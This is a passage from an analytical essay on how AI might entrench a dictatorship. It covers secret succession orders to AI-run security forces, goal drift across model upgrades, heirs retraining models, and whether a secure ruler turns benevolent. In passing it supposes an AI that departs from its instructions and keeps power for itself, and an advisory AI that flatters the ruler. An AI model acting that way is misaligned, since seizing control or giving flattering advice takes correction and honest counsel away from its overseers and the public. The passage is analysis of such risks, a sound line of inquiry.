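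AI might let a ruler name a successor in secret. He could leave a sealed instruction for the AI commanding his security forces to obey that person after his death. The successor would have no power to use against the ruler in the meantime, but would gain control of the forces when he needed them to deter rivals. In principle, this would solve both the crown-prince problem and the weak-successor problem that Meng describes. But officials might plot because they did not know whom they would soon serve, and someone would have to prove to the AI that the ruler had died.

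He could go further and order the AI to refuse certain commands from any successor, such as an order to hold elections. If he kept the ability to change those instructions, a thief with his credentials could change them too, and so might an heir who inherited the credentials. Giving up that ability would mean giving up some of his own power while still alive, which few personalist rulers have been willing to do for any institution.

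### What could still bring the regime down

Domestic control protects a regime least against foreign rivals. A regime devoted to its founder's goals might refuse reforms that other countries used to grow richer, and then lose a war to them. Economic failure could also end the regime, though more slowly, since an automated state needs a steady supply of electricity and new chips. AI might prevent economic failure by speeding up growth, but it would give the regime no advantage over rival states with equally good AI.

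To keep up with foreign enemies, the regime would have to replace its AI regularly, and every replacement resembles a succession. Suppose it installs a new model every two years, and each upgrade has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a serious change in the system's goals that nobody corrects. Over a century, the chance of at least one such change is about 22 percent. Keeping the old model would avoid this risk but leave the regime weaker against those enemies.

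A model that departed from its instructions might end the ruler's control without freeing anyone, because it could keep power for itself. Similarly, in 70 percent of the cases where a ruler's death brought down a regime, a new dictatorship had replaced it a year later.

Heirs are probably the people most likely to undo a founder's plans if the AI lets them. Nikita Khrushchev, for example, served Stalin for years before denouncing him in 1956. An heir who controls the engineers could order them to retrain the model that interprets the founder's wishes, or tell it that the founder would have changed his mind. Finnveden and colleagues' scheme is designed to prevent this, but it works only if the systems checking one another can resist the person who pays for them.

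### Would a secure ruler become more benevolent?

If one person held power securely for a very long time, everyone else's future would depend heavily on what that person wanted. Some writers on AI safety are cautiously optimistic about this. They argue that dictators cause most suffering out of fear, greed or ignorance. A dictator represses people who might overthrow him, exploits people because he needs their labour, and lets people starve because officials lie to him about the harvest.

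A ruler with loyal and extremely capable AI would have none of these reasons. He could make everyone else rich at almost no cost to himself, and decades of honest advice and criticism might make him a better person. These optimists also worry that if many people had AI that could invent new weapons, competition between them might be more dangerous than a single ruler.

Pessimists reply that the person who wins such power is unlikely to be typical. Personalist rulers usually gain power by betraying colleagues, and the qualities that helped them do so may not fade once the danger has passed. The AI's advice might not be honest either, since the ruler could choose a system that flatters him.

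History cannot settle the dispute, because even Stalin had to fear death, foreign armies and his own guards. Oil states offer a partial test, since their rulers depend less than most rulers do on their people's labour. Kuwait's and Qatar's ruling families share a great deal with their citizens, though much less with migrant workers. In Equatorial Guinea, where Teodoro Obiang has ruled since overthrowing his uncle in 1979, oil made the ruling family very rich while most people stayed poor. Obiang has faced coup plots and has supporters to pay, so optimists can fairly say he has never been secure. Still, the rulers of all three countries could afford to be generous to their citizens, and only Kuwait's and Qatar's were.

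Chiang Ching-kuo, the dictator who inherited power in Taiwan from his father, ended 38 years of martial law in 1987. He was under pressure from the opposition at home and from the United States, so his case does little to support the idea that security makes rulers kinder. He was also free to reverse his father's policy, which an heir bound by AI-enforced instructions could not do even if he came to disagree with them.
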